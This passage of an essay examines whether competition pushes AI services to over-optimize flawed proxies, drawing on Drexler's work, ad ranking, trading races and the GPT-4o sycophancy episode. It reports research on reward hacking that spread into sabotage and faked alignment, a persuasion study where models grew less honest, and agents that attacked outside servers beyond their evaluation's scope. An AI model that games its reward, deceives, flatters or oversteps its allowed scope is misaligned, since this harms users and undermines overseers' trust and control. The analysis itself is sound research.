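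Aouad and colleagues conclude that a provider should increase optimization in step with the logarithm of its data. Otherwise it either misses improvements or risks over-optimizing. But a provider under pressure from rivals will find it much easier to raise n than to gather hundreds of thousands of new judgments, because raising n takes only a change of setting and a larger computing bill.

Not every experiment finds a downturn. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a model trained to criticize and check mathematical solutions improved results at every number of candidates tested, including numbers larger than those used in training. But the largest number tested was only 16, and the invented service above is also still improving at 16.

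### When harder optimization is harmless

Over-optimization cannot occur if the proxy is exact. For example, a proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. If it accepts a proof, the theorem holds, however many attempts the service needed. The customer only has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Further search then wastes computing at worst.

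*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes a perfect general-purpose verifier as a rare exception, and notes that a wrong answer can still pass a finite set of software tests or score well on a reward model. As a service generates more answers, the chance that at least one is right keeps rising, but the customer benefits only if the service can tell which answer is right.

An imperfect test limits how much repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose 20 per cent of a coding service's attempts are correct and pass the tests, while another 5 per cent pass but are wrong. If the service keeps trying until something passes, 80 per cent of the programs it delivers will be correct, and allowing more attempts will not raise that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier research that found such a limit and found that the best number of attempts is often small. One likely reason is that problems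 still unsolved after many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

An inexact proxy may also be safe if its errors don't grow as it is optimized harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large (the tail of its distribution). If very large errors are much rarer than very large differences in quality, the top-scoring answer is probably good. If they are more common, the top score is probably a mistake, and comparing more answers makes it easier to find one. Ordinary testing is unlikely to show which case applies, because a sample of typical answers contains few of the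 extreme cases that strong selection picks out.

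## Could stronger optimization keep a service on its task?

In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that optimizing a service more strongly can make it safer. He observes that people who treat "optimization power" as a danger usually assume open-ended goals and few limits on resources. If the task is bounded and resources cost something, he expects stronger optimization to remove whatever the task does not need.

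### The race car and the bus

Drexler points out that a competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. No rule has to keep passengers out of the race car, because engineers have removed every seat but one to save weight and make it faster. A family car, which is not optimized to an extreme in any direction, can carry a few passengers and go fairly fast.

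He thinks AI development works the same way. A translation system that could also plan routes would need a larger model and more computation per page, so a developer who cares about cost will leave route planning out. Stronger optimization leaves less capacity for anything except translation.

Stronger optimization may remove some of the capabilities a service would need to misbehave. Drexler considers "perverse plans", in which a system reaches its target by an unexpected route with bad side effects. To find such a plan, the system must model parts of the world outside its task, which takes information, memory and time. If developers have trimmed all three for efficiency, the system may be unable to find one. Developers don't have to anticipate the plan for this to help, so Drexler counts it as protection even against risks nobody has considered.

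He also expects competition to strengthen the effect. Rival services have to deliver results quickly and cheaply, and the pressure to reduce model size, training time and running costs removes off-task activity. He writes that highly optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If he is right, the fifth step of the commercial argument is good news, because a market that raises optimization strength also keeps each service narrow.

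Drexler allows that a service might perform tasks its developers don't know about. He rules out only tasks that both use a lot of resources and are irrelevant to the service's objectives. A service can therefore still do irrelevant things that use few resources, or misbehave in resource-intensive ways that raise its score. For example, a delivery-routing service might use a lot of computing to learn which streets the police seldom watch, if drivers who speed there deliver more parcels.

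### What the argument requires

Drexler requires the service's objective to be bounded in space, time and scope. The objective must also penalize resource use and off-task effects, which are consequences of the service's work that fall outside the task. He calls these "natural conditions for AI services".

A service with a bounded objective gets no reward for distant or long-term effects, so it does not aim at them. Unintended effects can still be large, though, like traffic fumes or the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The cost of resources leads optimization to remove spare capability, as in the race car. Drexler limits the claim that stronger optimization will "actively reduce unwanted consequences" to objectives that also penalize harmful side effects.

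A market meets the first condition fairly often, as when the service translates a page or plans a route. Other services, such as a companion chatbot that talks to the same person every evening, have less obvious limits. Drexler himself warns that systems able to act flexibly in the world of human information could support anything from manipulating politics to absorbing people's attention, and that following the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors", even when people apply it with good intentions.

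Providers also pay for chips and electricity, which gives them a reason to cut waste, but not necessarily to use less in total. If another dollar of computing brings in two dollars of revenue, a provider that optimizes well will spend it. Drexler has since acknowledged that although pressure for speed and economy pushes large language models to become smaller and more efficient, demand for them grows as they become more capable, and so do their total resource use and unintended consequences. And providers pay only for their own resources, not for their users' attention.

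The condition on off-task effects is the hardest for a market to meet. Suppose a delivery-routing service can send vans through quiet residential streets. Each shortcut saves the delivery firm $1 a day and does $3 of harm to residents through noise and danger. A weak search finds 20 such shortcuts, so the firm gains $20 a day and the residents suffer $60 of harm. A strong search finds 200, which raises the firm's gain to $200 and the harm to $600, even though the service still only plans routes.

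If the service's score deducted the residents' $3 loss, or even $1.01 of it, none of these shortcuts would be worth taking, and the strong search would look for savings elsewhere. Drexler is therefore right that the same optimization can work for people or against them depending on the costs in the objective. But the residents are not the firm's customers, and the firm has little reason to count their losses unless something such as legal liability makes it pay for them.

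Someone also has to measure the off-task effects. Drexler proposes AI models that predict human approval, trained on large collections of people's opinions. Language models can now make such predictions reasonably well, and a provider could use one to flag routes that residents would resent. But the prediction would be another proxy that the service could over-optimize.

Drexler says in the report that the weight on computing costs need not match market prices, because developers can choose it to shape the system. They might weight memory at ten times its real price during training, so that the service drops more of what it does not need. That could well make the service safer. But if the extra memory would have improved results by more than it really cost, a rival that used the market price would have the more profitable product. The option therefore strengthens the argument as advice to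 developers but weakens it as a forecast of what they will do, especially where competition leaves them little freedom to choose protective weights.

### Specialized systems and prompted general models

A race car has one seat because its designers built it for racing, but a service that runs on a general language model may be specialized only by its instructions. A model told only to translate can still plan routes or write software. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler's report neglected such models, and that they have changed how people should think about specialization.

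General models also weaken another of Drexler's safeguards. He points out that a system's outputs cannot contain information that was absent from its inputs in both training and use. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics data that contains no language. This safeguard works for a system given only road maps, but it restricts a general model much less, because the model's training text already covers an enormous range of subjects.

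Further training does not necessarily remove a model's surplus skills. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to modify, to follow a short set of rules. Its scores on tests of scientific knowledge and instruction-following dropped after the first of three training stages, then recovered to near their original level. The training was meant to change the model's character, not to make it cheaper to run. A training objective that does not penalize size creates no pressure to remove unused skills.

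Whether a provider would pay to remove abilities its service doesn't need depends largely on volume. Suppose a firm translates 10 million pages a month with a general model, at 0.2 cents of computing per page. A specialized model would halve that cost, saving $120,000 a year. If building and updating it costs $300,000 a year, the firm will stay with the general model. At 100 million pages a month, the specialized model would save $1.2 million a year, more than it costs. The race-car effect should therefore appear first in the largest and most routine services, while smaller ones keep using systems that can do far more than their task requires.

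In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler makes a broader economic case for small, specialized models. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more training text. The computing used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. He estimates that the smaller models would also do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar. Large general models would still exist, mainly to direct the specialized ones.

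Drexler concedes that results so far have been limited. Building a specialist model takes people who know the field, and few of them work at AI companies, so scaling up general models became "the path of least resistance". He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle by helping cardiologists or materials scientists build their own models. The arithmetic gives a good reason to expect more specialization, but the essay offers weak evidence that it has happened. Its figures on industry adoption come from an AI-written summary that Drexler tells readers not to cite as fact.

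Another critic of the original report, like Ngo, expected one integrated system to beat a collection of specialized parts, given enough computing and data. Drexler replied that flexible optimization is usually a strong constraint on behavior, though people had come to see it as the problem in itself. The critic accepted this for the task-focused machine learning of the time. He thought the danger lay in a different ability, which humans have, to quickly perform well in an unfamiliar field. General language models have some of that ability, so a provider that builds a service on one starts with the kind of system the critic had in mind.

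### When narrow training changes other behavior

Several experiments suggest that hard training on one task can disturb a general model's other capabilities. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

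Reward hacking is closer to the commercial case than insecure code, which buyers seldom want. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that were open to such tricks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

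Jose and Stastny reproduced the basic effect with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct programs would fail, gave the model hints about possible exploits, and rewarded it for passing. They then tested it in staged situations unrelated to coding. In one, it was a trading assistant that could gain a larger role by fabricating evidence of misconduct by a human colleague. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

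Jose and Stastny also trained the model on a version of the same tasks with the flaws repaired, and misalignment stayed lower. This partly supports Drexler, because the extra misalignment came from a score that rewarded cheating, and hard training on a narrow task was not enough to cause it. But a provider can't always tell whether its own score rewards cheating. The flawed version was also an extreme case, because only cheating could earn the reward, whereas most commercial tests reward honest work most of the time.

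Attempts to prevent cheating from leading to wider misalignment did not work reliably. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did not become misaligned in other ways. However, Jose and Stastny note that a separate replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behavior. The model came to describe cheating favorably, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55) than without them (0.25 to 0.36).

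Other experiments found much less spread. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking, then tested it on new tasks. On one set of coding problems, which the model could pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests, its rate of hacking rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The rate rose only slightly on a second set and on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting grateful phrases. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to hack scored zero on the main test of misalignment, although some misaligned behavior appeared elsewhere.

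Khursheed and colleagues first taught some of their models a set of rules, including one against gaming an evaluation. These models still learned to hack the coding tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the rules did not reduce the hacking. A provider that trains a service to be honest and then trains it hard to maximize a faulty score may therefore undo part of that honesty training.

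Stronger optimization can even do the opposite of what the race-car argument predicts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that could solve mathematical problems properly switched to exploits that earned a high reward with little effort. Cost-sensitive optimization removes whatever the score does not require. If cheating takes less effort than doing the task, the service can become leaner, as Drexler predicts, by losing the skill the customer is paying for.

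Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training sooner. They trained twelve open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the twelve models became misaligned in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so experiments with small models may miss the problem. When misalignment appeared, it came after the model had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task.

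Early stopping is a form of moderate optimization, and how much a provider gives up by using it depends on how the market rewards the remaining 7 per cent. A provider with a threshold payoff loses little, but in a race for rank, a provider that stops early may lose to one that does not. In two of the seven affected runs, the model had to stop at 75 and 87 per cent of the task, which few providers would accept for a product they sell on performance.

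Stopping training early may also hide the problem instead of preventing it. For one of the two consistently affected models, the early-stopped version still behaved much like the fully trained one when Schreiber and Goldstein gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong case of a model that learned the task at least as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

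Researchers do not yet agree on why the effects of narrow training spread beyond the training task, or on how to measure that spread. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. The rate may also partly reflect a general loss of ability. The experiments show that the effects can spread, but not how often this happens in commercial services.

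In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a bounded evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an outside company. The evaluation group METR found that the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which rewards rule-breaking could contribute to such incidents, but they did not test this.

### Drexler's later account of the danger

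Drexler's recent writing focuses more on harm from services that succeed at their task. *The Resource Frame* (2026), a revision of his November 2025 essay, compares AI systems to domestic animals. Farmers bred cattle for milk, and dairy cows now produce far more than their wild ancestors did but cannot manage without people. Developers similarly select AI systems for being useful and pleasing, so Drexler does not expect a drive for survival to emerge by default.

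He does not conclude that the systems will be safe. His main example is the social media algorithm that maximizes engagement and produces addiction and polarization. He writes that such systems are "doing what they were selected to do". He also lists profit maximization by "AI/corporate entities" as one way goal-directed or self-preserving behavior could still arise. In the same passage, the first version of the essay named economic pressure and added "beware!"

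The limits he recommends have changed as well. In 2019 he expected optimization to remove capabilities that a task did not need. He now describes services that carry out tasks within scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability", and says that a smarter system is better in every role. This suits prompted general models, because their surplus abilities matter less if they can't access bank accounts or outside servers. But someone has to set and enforce those limits, which isn't necessary when the capability itself has been removed. Limits on authority also do little about the engagement algorithm, because the only authority it needs is to choose what people see next.

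## Do advertising and persuasion services show the pattern?

Drexler expected problems from services that compete for attention. In his 2019 report, he says AI developers face perverse incentives when their success depends on demand for what their systems produce, because advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful, just as news stories that maximize attention are often false. Elsewhere he compares such advice to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. The race-car effect offers no protection here, because appealing falsehoods help a service persuade people.

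Drexler's remedy for services that give advice is for developers to score the advice by what happens if the client follows it, ignoring how likely the client is to do so. A mortgage adviser scored this way would not score higher by exaggerating the merits of a loan. But an advertiser pays for the chance that the viewer will act, so an advertising service that ignored this chance would not be doing its task.

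Advertising also separates the advertiser, who buys the service, from the viewer, whom it influences. If an advertisement misleads the viewer into a bad purchase, the loss is an externality, and the advertiser may be entirely satisfied.

### An experiment with competing messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They used two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the article.

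The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 different characters. As each character, it compared two messages, wrote out its thoughts and chose the one it preferred. El and Zou then used two methods to train the models that wrote the messages. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the message that most of the characters preferred. Text feedback does the same, and also trains the model to predict what the characters thought of both messages.

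Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, each trained model competed against its original version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the gain as percentage points above a 50 per cent win rate, and the harm as the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged. RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TFB for text feedback.

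| Task and harm | Model | Gain, RFT | Gain, TFB | Harm before | Harm after RFT | Harm after TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 6.26 | 5.93 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
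| | Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The largest change was in Qwen's social-media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. Both methods reduced Llama's disinformation on the same task, although it started much higher and still ended above Qwen's.

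Most of the harms remained uncommon. Text feedback increased Llama's rate of misrepresentation by 14 per cent, from about 23 misleading sales pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation by more than half but hardly changed its share of wins, so customers can't have been rewarding the extra falsehoods, at least in that case.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different models and training methods. The "6.3% increase in sales" comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the accompanying 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain under text feedback with Qwen's harms under rejection fine-tuning. Llama's disinformation rose slightly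 more than the quoted figure and its populism somewhat less, so the mixing does not always exaggerate the harm. Only the social-media figures all come from the same model and method. The sales figure is also a share of head-to-head wins, so it does not measure whether customers would buy more in total.

Some of the measures are crude. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, so the measure includes correct figures from elsewhere and misses false claims without numbers. The test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be false. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 sampled messages, but this doesn't show whether the labels capture the harm.

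### How far the simulated audience can be trusted

El and Zou checked one of their simulated results with people. They showed participants 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated audience's 55.9 per cent.

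The statistical test treated all 925 answers as independent, but they came from only 38 people, each of whom judged about half of the 49 pairs. The published calculation therefore overstates how certain the result is. More importantly, the participants bought nothing and could not discover that a description was wrong. A real customer who orders a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one may return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication, which could reduce the harm.

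The 20 characters were also an odd audience. They came from a collection of dialogue personas, and the examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The gains persisted more consistently than the harms when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and on average misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. But disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average, encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly, and disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four combinations of model and method.

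The experiment also used fairly weak optimization, with two candidate messages for each example and a single pass through the training data. It compared models before and after this training, but didn't track how they changed as optimization pressure increased. It supports the claim that competing for approval can make a narrow service less honest, even when it is instructed to be honest. It can't show when further training would stop bringing gains, or how bad the messages would be by then.

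A firm that wanted to go further would face few obstacles from its supplier. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial interface, which rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### What stronger ad ranking earns

The largest persuasion services in use today choose advertisements. When someone opens Facebook, an automated auction decides which ad fills each space. Roughly, it multiplies what each advertiser will pay for a sale by the predicted chance that this viewer will buy, and shows the ad with the highest result. Better predictions therefore raise the platform's income even if no advertiser bids more.

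Suppose 500 runners and 500 students view a page. A shoe shop bids $30 per sale and would sell to 4 of the runners and none of the students. An online course provider bids $20 per sale and would sell to 4 of the students and none of the runners. With a weak model that predicts only each ad's average sales rate, the platform values the shoe ad at $120 per thousand viewers and the course ad at $80, so it shows everyone the shoe ad and earns $120. With a stronger model that distinguishes the two groups, it shows the shoe ad to the runners and the course ad to the students, and earns $200.

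If the course is good, everyone is better off. If it is a fraud, the stronger model has produced four more victims than the weaker one would have. The platform receives the same payment either way, so the auction alone creates no incentive to distinguish the two cases.

Meta regularly tells investors what better ranking has achieved. For the third quarter of 2025, PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* reports that conversions for app advertisements rose nearly 3 per cent after Meta extended a shared model to them. (A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an installation.) In Meta's tests on Instagram, a new ranking model that used more data and computing power raised conversions by more than 2 per cent.

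Meta has since reported larger gains. On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta (2026) said improved models of its users, combined with its main ad-ranking model, had increased clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3 per cent and conversions by 15.7 per cent. It had also begun using language models to predict the best ad for each person instead of scoring every possible ad separately. An early trial of language models that infer users' preferences raised one type of conversion on Instagram by 1 per cent.

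Ad revenue in that quarter was $59.4 billion, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta showed 14 per cent more ads and charged 12 per cent more per ad. It attributed the higher price to better ad performance, economic conditions and exchange rates, so the contribution of stronger ranking is unclear. The conversion figures are Meta's own, and some of the additional buyers may have switched from competing shops or might have bought anyway.

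Even so, this is good evidence for the first two steps of the commercial argument. Advertisers pay for results, stronger optimization produces more of them, and Meta keeps investing in it. Conversions are a fairly good proxy for what advertisers want, much better than clicks, so advertisers have little reason to complain about over-optimization. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects to charge for more of its AI products in the same way, with businesses paying only when Meta gets them results, which would tie Meta's income even more closely to the score.

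The evidence for a race between providers is weaker. Meta's income rises with every extra conversion, so it would have a reason to improve its ad ranking even without a rival. Competition may add to that incentive, since advertisers can move their budgets elsewhere, but Meta's figures don't separate the two motives.

The underlying technology has also become broader. In its account of the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) described three giant models that run Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations, and said it was working to combine them into one. Choosing an ad is as bounded a task as before, but the system that does it may soon also choose the other content the viewer sees.

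### Scam advertising

Jacobs's *Meta is still profiting from scam ads despite promises to crack down* summarizes internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Staff estimated in late 2024 that about 10 per cent of annual revenue, or $16 billion, came from ads for scams and banned products. They also estimated that there were 15 billion "higher risk" ads a day with signs of fraud, worth about $7 billion a year. Users who engaged with scam ads were more likely to see others, because the system that personalizes ads treated their interest like any other.

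Meta runs a separate system to detect fraud, but according to the documents, Meta blocked advertisers only when the system rated them at least 95 per cent likely to be frauds. If the system correctly rates 1,000 advertisers as 90 per cent likely to be frauds, about 900 of them are frauds, and all 1,000 can continue to advertise. Banning them would protect many users, but it would also exclude about 100 honest businesses, and Meta would lose the income from the whole group.

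Since 2024 Meta has instead made advertisers it suspects of fraud pay more to win an auction, which it calls "penalty bidding". This puts part of the cost of fraud into the ranking score, as Drexler recommended for off-task effects. A Meta spokesman said the change reduced the problem. But the penalty only works when another advertiser wants the same viewers. In the example above, nobody else is bidding for the students, so the fraudulent course would still reach them and the platform would collect a higher price.

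A Meta spokesman said these documents presented "a selective view", according to NDTV's *A 2025 Report Showed Meta Earned $7 Billion A Year*. Meta also calls the 10 per cent estimate rough and too inclusive, IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports. The company says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone complained, and that user complaints about such ads fell by more than half over 18 months. It wants verified advertisers to supply 90 per cent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026.

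If the figure for complaints is accurate, the harm fell while Meta was still improving its ranking models, so stronger ranking doesn't necessarily mean more fraud. The documents don't compare the share of scam ads under weaker and stronger ranking models. They do suggest that a service can become much better at its task while the damage depends on separate enforcement decisions, and that those decisions cost Meta revenue.

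People who check for harm can also end up relying on a poor proxy. Japanese regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's public ad library. According to Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), which carries a later Reuters report on the documents, Meta staff identified the most common searches, ran them repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared. This removed real scams, but it also made regulators' search results look cleaner than the platform as a whole. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the compulsory advertiser checks that Meta had feared. Meta then used the method in other countries. Staff did this, not the ad-ranking service, but it makes a fall in visible scams weak evidence that the service has become safer.

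Courts may eventually produce firmer findings. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that it had profited from scam ads and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### Time spent

An ad platform needs viewers as well as advertisers, so it also optimizes what people see between the ads. Meta told investors in July that its revenue depends on how engaging its services are and how well it earns money from that engagement. Time spent on Instagram had grown by more than 10 per cent in a year, which the company attributed largely to better recommendations. Time spent watching video on Facebook had grown by 9 per cent.

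These totals come from many small steps. Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, increased the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 per cent. Almost no user could notice a change that small, but a company with billions of users can measure it and keep it. This is probably how optimization strength keeps rising in practice while the task stays the same, which is the fifth step of the commercial argument.

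The company described time spent and resharing as strong signs that it was matching people with the right content. That may be true for someone who finds better videos and enjoys them. The claim is less convincing for someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and stopped after an hour, because both viewers raise the same score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagined a similar case, in which a ranking service counts revenue and engagement but leaves out the community's well-being.

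Meta now lets Instagram users describe in ordinary language what they want to see, and Facebook has a similar feature. According to early results, more than 80 per cent of people who engage with the Facebook feature keep using it. These features bring the proxy being optimized closer to what users say they want, at least for those who use them.

In August 2026 Meta reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general to settle litigation over teenagers' mental health and social media. The agreement provides for payments of up to about $18.59 billion, according to Meta's third-quarter results (2026). It doesn't establish that ranking caused compulsive use or how much harm ranking did, because a settlement is not a court finding.

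TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta agreed to measures designed to limit how much children and teenagers use its services, and published an open letter calling on YouTube and TikTok to adopt them too. Under the contest model, we would expect this from a provider that has to slow down. If only Meta limits teenagers' time, some of that time will go to its rivals, whereas a common limit would leave Meta's share roughly unchanged.

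### A chatbot that pleased its users too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that it had optimized for approval. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure in a follow-up post in May. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the chatbot's answers. Together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People tend to rate answers that agree with them highly, so training on the ratings can teach a model to agree. OpenAI did not say how much of the effect came from the ratings reward alone.

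In OpenAI's tests before release, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it because of the positive signals from users. So a direct comparison of which version people prefer, the kind of evidence that would persuade a buyer to choose a service, favored the worse model.

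ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a narrow service in Drexler's sense, but the target was narrow and the model only talked to users. The episode also shows that a provider under commercial pressure can give up a higher score. OpenAI had good reason to do so, because the model was flattering OpenAI's own customers and many of them disliked the flattery. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent ad is not Meta's customer in the same sense and can't switch to a different ad-ranking service.

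Users also noticed the change because the chatbot's manner altered within days. If the same shift had been spread over two years of small updates, it might have passed every user trial without causing an outcry. OpenAI said it would in future be willing to block a release over behavior problems even when user trials were favorable. Keeping that promise will sometimes mean withholding the version its users prefer.

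## Do trading services show the pattern?

Advertising provides only weak evidence that providers push each other to optimize harder. Trading is a clearer test because the payoff in some of its contests depends almost entirely on rank, with the fastest firm taking the whole profit. The task is narrow and people are too slow for it, which is why Drexler thinks trading favors direct AI control.

### The race for a stale price

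A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share and earns the spread, the gap between its two prices. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.01 on two exchanges, A and B.

1. Heavy buying on exchange A pushes the price there up to £10.05.
2. The offer on exchange B is now stale, because it still stands at £10.01.
3. Several trading firms send orders to buy at £10.01 on exchange B, while the market maker sends a message withdrawing the offer.
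4. Exchange B processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a trading firm's order comes first, that firm gets the shares at £10.01 and can sell them on exchange A for about 4p more. The other firms get nothing.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes it to the design of the exchanges. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, the exchange must still process one message first, so one firm gains by being first. If a market maker and four trading firms are equally fast, the market maker withdraws its offer in time in only one race out of five. It charges a wider spread to cover its losses in the other four, and ordinary investors pay that spread.

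Budish and colleagues examined one such trade, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per contract hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to win the trade without reducing the profit. The profit depends on how far one price moves before the other catches up, and faster traders do not make prices move less.

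Firms therefore kept spending to build microwave links between cities, put their algorithms into hardware, and rent space beside exchanges and even on their roofs. Within about a decade, they went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and sometimes billionths. This closely fits the fifth step of the commercial argument, since optimization strength rose greatly while the task stayed the same. However, much of the effort went into cables and chips, and a system can win these races without being intelligent.

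### How often firms race, and who pays

Latency arbitrage is hard to measure because ordinary exchange data omit failed orders from traders who were too slow. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2022) solves this by using the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for nine weeks in 2015, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel.

For the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, Aquilina and colleagues counted 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Small random delays inside the exchange's computers let a message that arrived slightly later win in only about 4 per cent of races. The contest model predicts heavy spending when small leads are this decisive.

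The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume, or 44 per cent under the broadest definition. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. These firms mostly took stale offers from others, since firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent of the offers and orders that racers traded against.

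The cost to investors was about half a basis point, or 0.005 per cent, of the value traded. A pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares a year would lose about £50,000, but the loss on any single trade would be too small to notice. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17 per cent. If other stock markets resemble London, the races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide.

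Those data are now eleven years old, and equipment has improved since, but no comparable measurement has replaced them. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a study of stale prices on cryptocurrency exchanges, still uses the London figures as its benchmark for traditional markets. The harm also has to be weighed against the benefits of electronic trading, which on the whole has made trading much cheaper than it was on trading floors. Most of that fall in costs came before the mid-2000s, though, so it does little to justify the later race from milliseconds to microseconds.

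The main problem here is an externality, with losses falling on market makers and investors who never bought the trading service. Over-optimization in the earlier sense is a lesser problem because a trading firm wants profit and measures profit, so its proxy is close to its true value. Most of the firms' spending on speed also only determines which of them collects the money.

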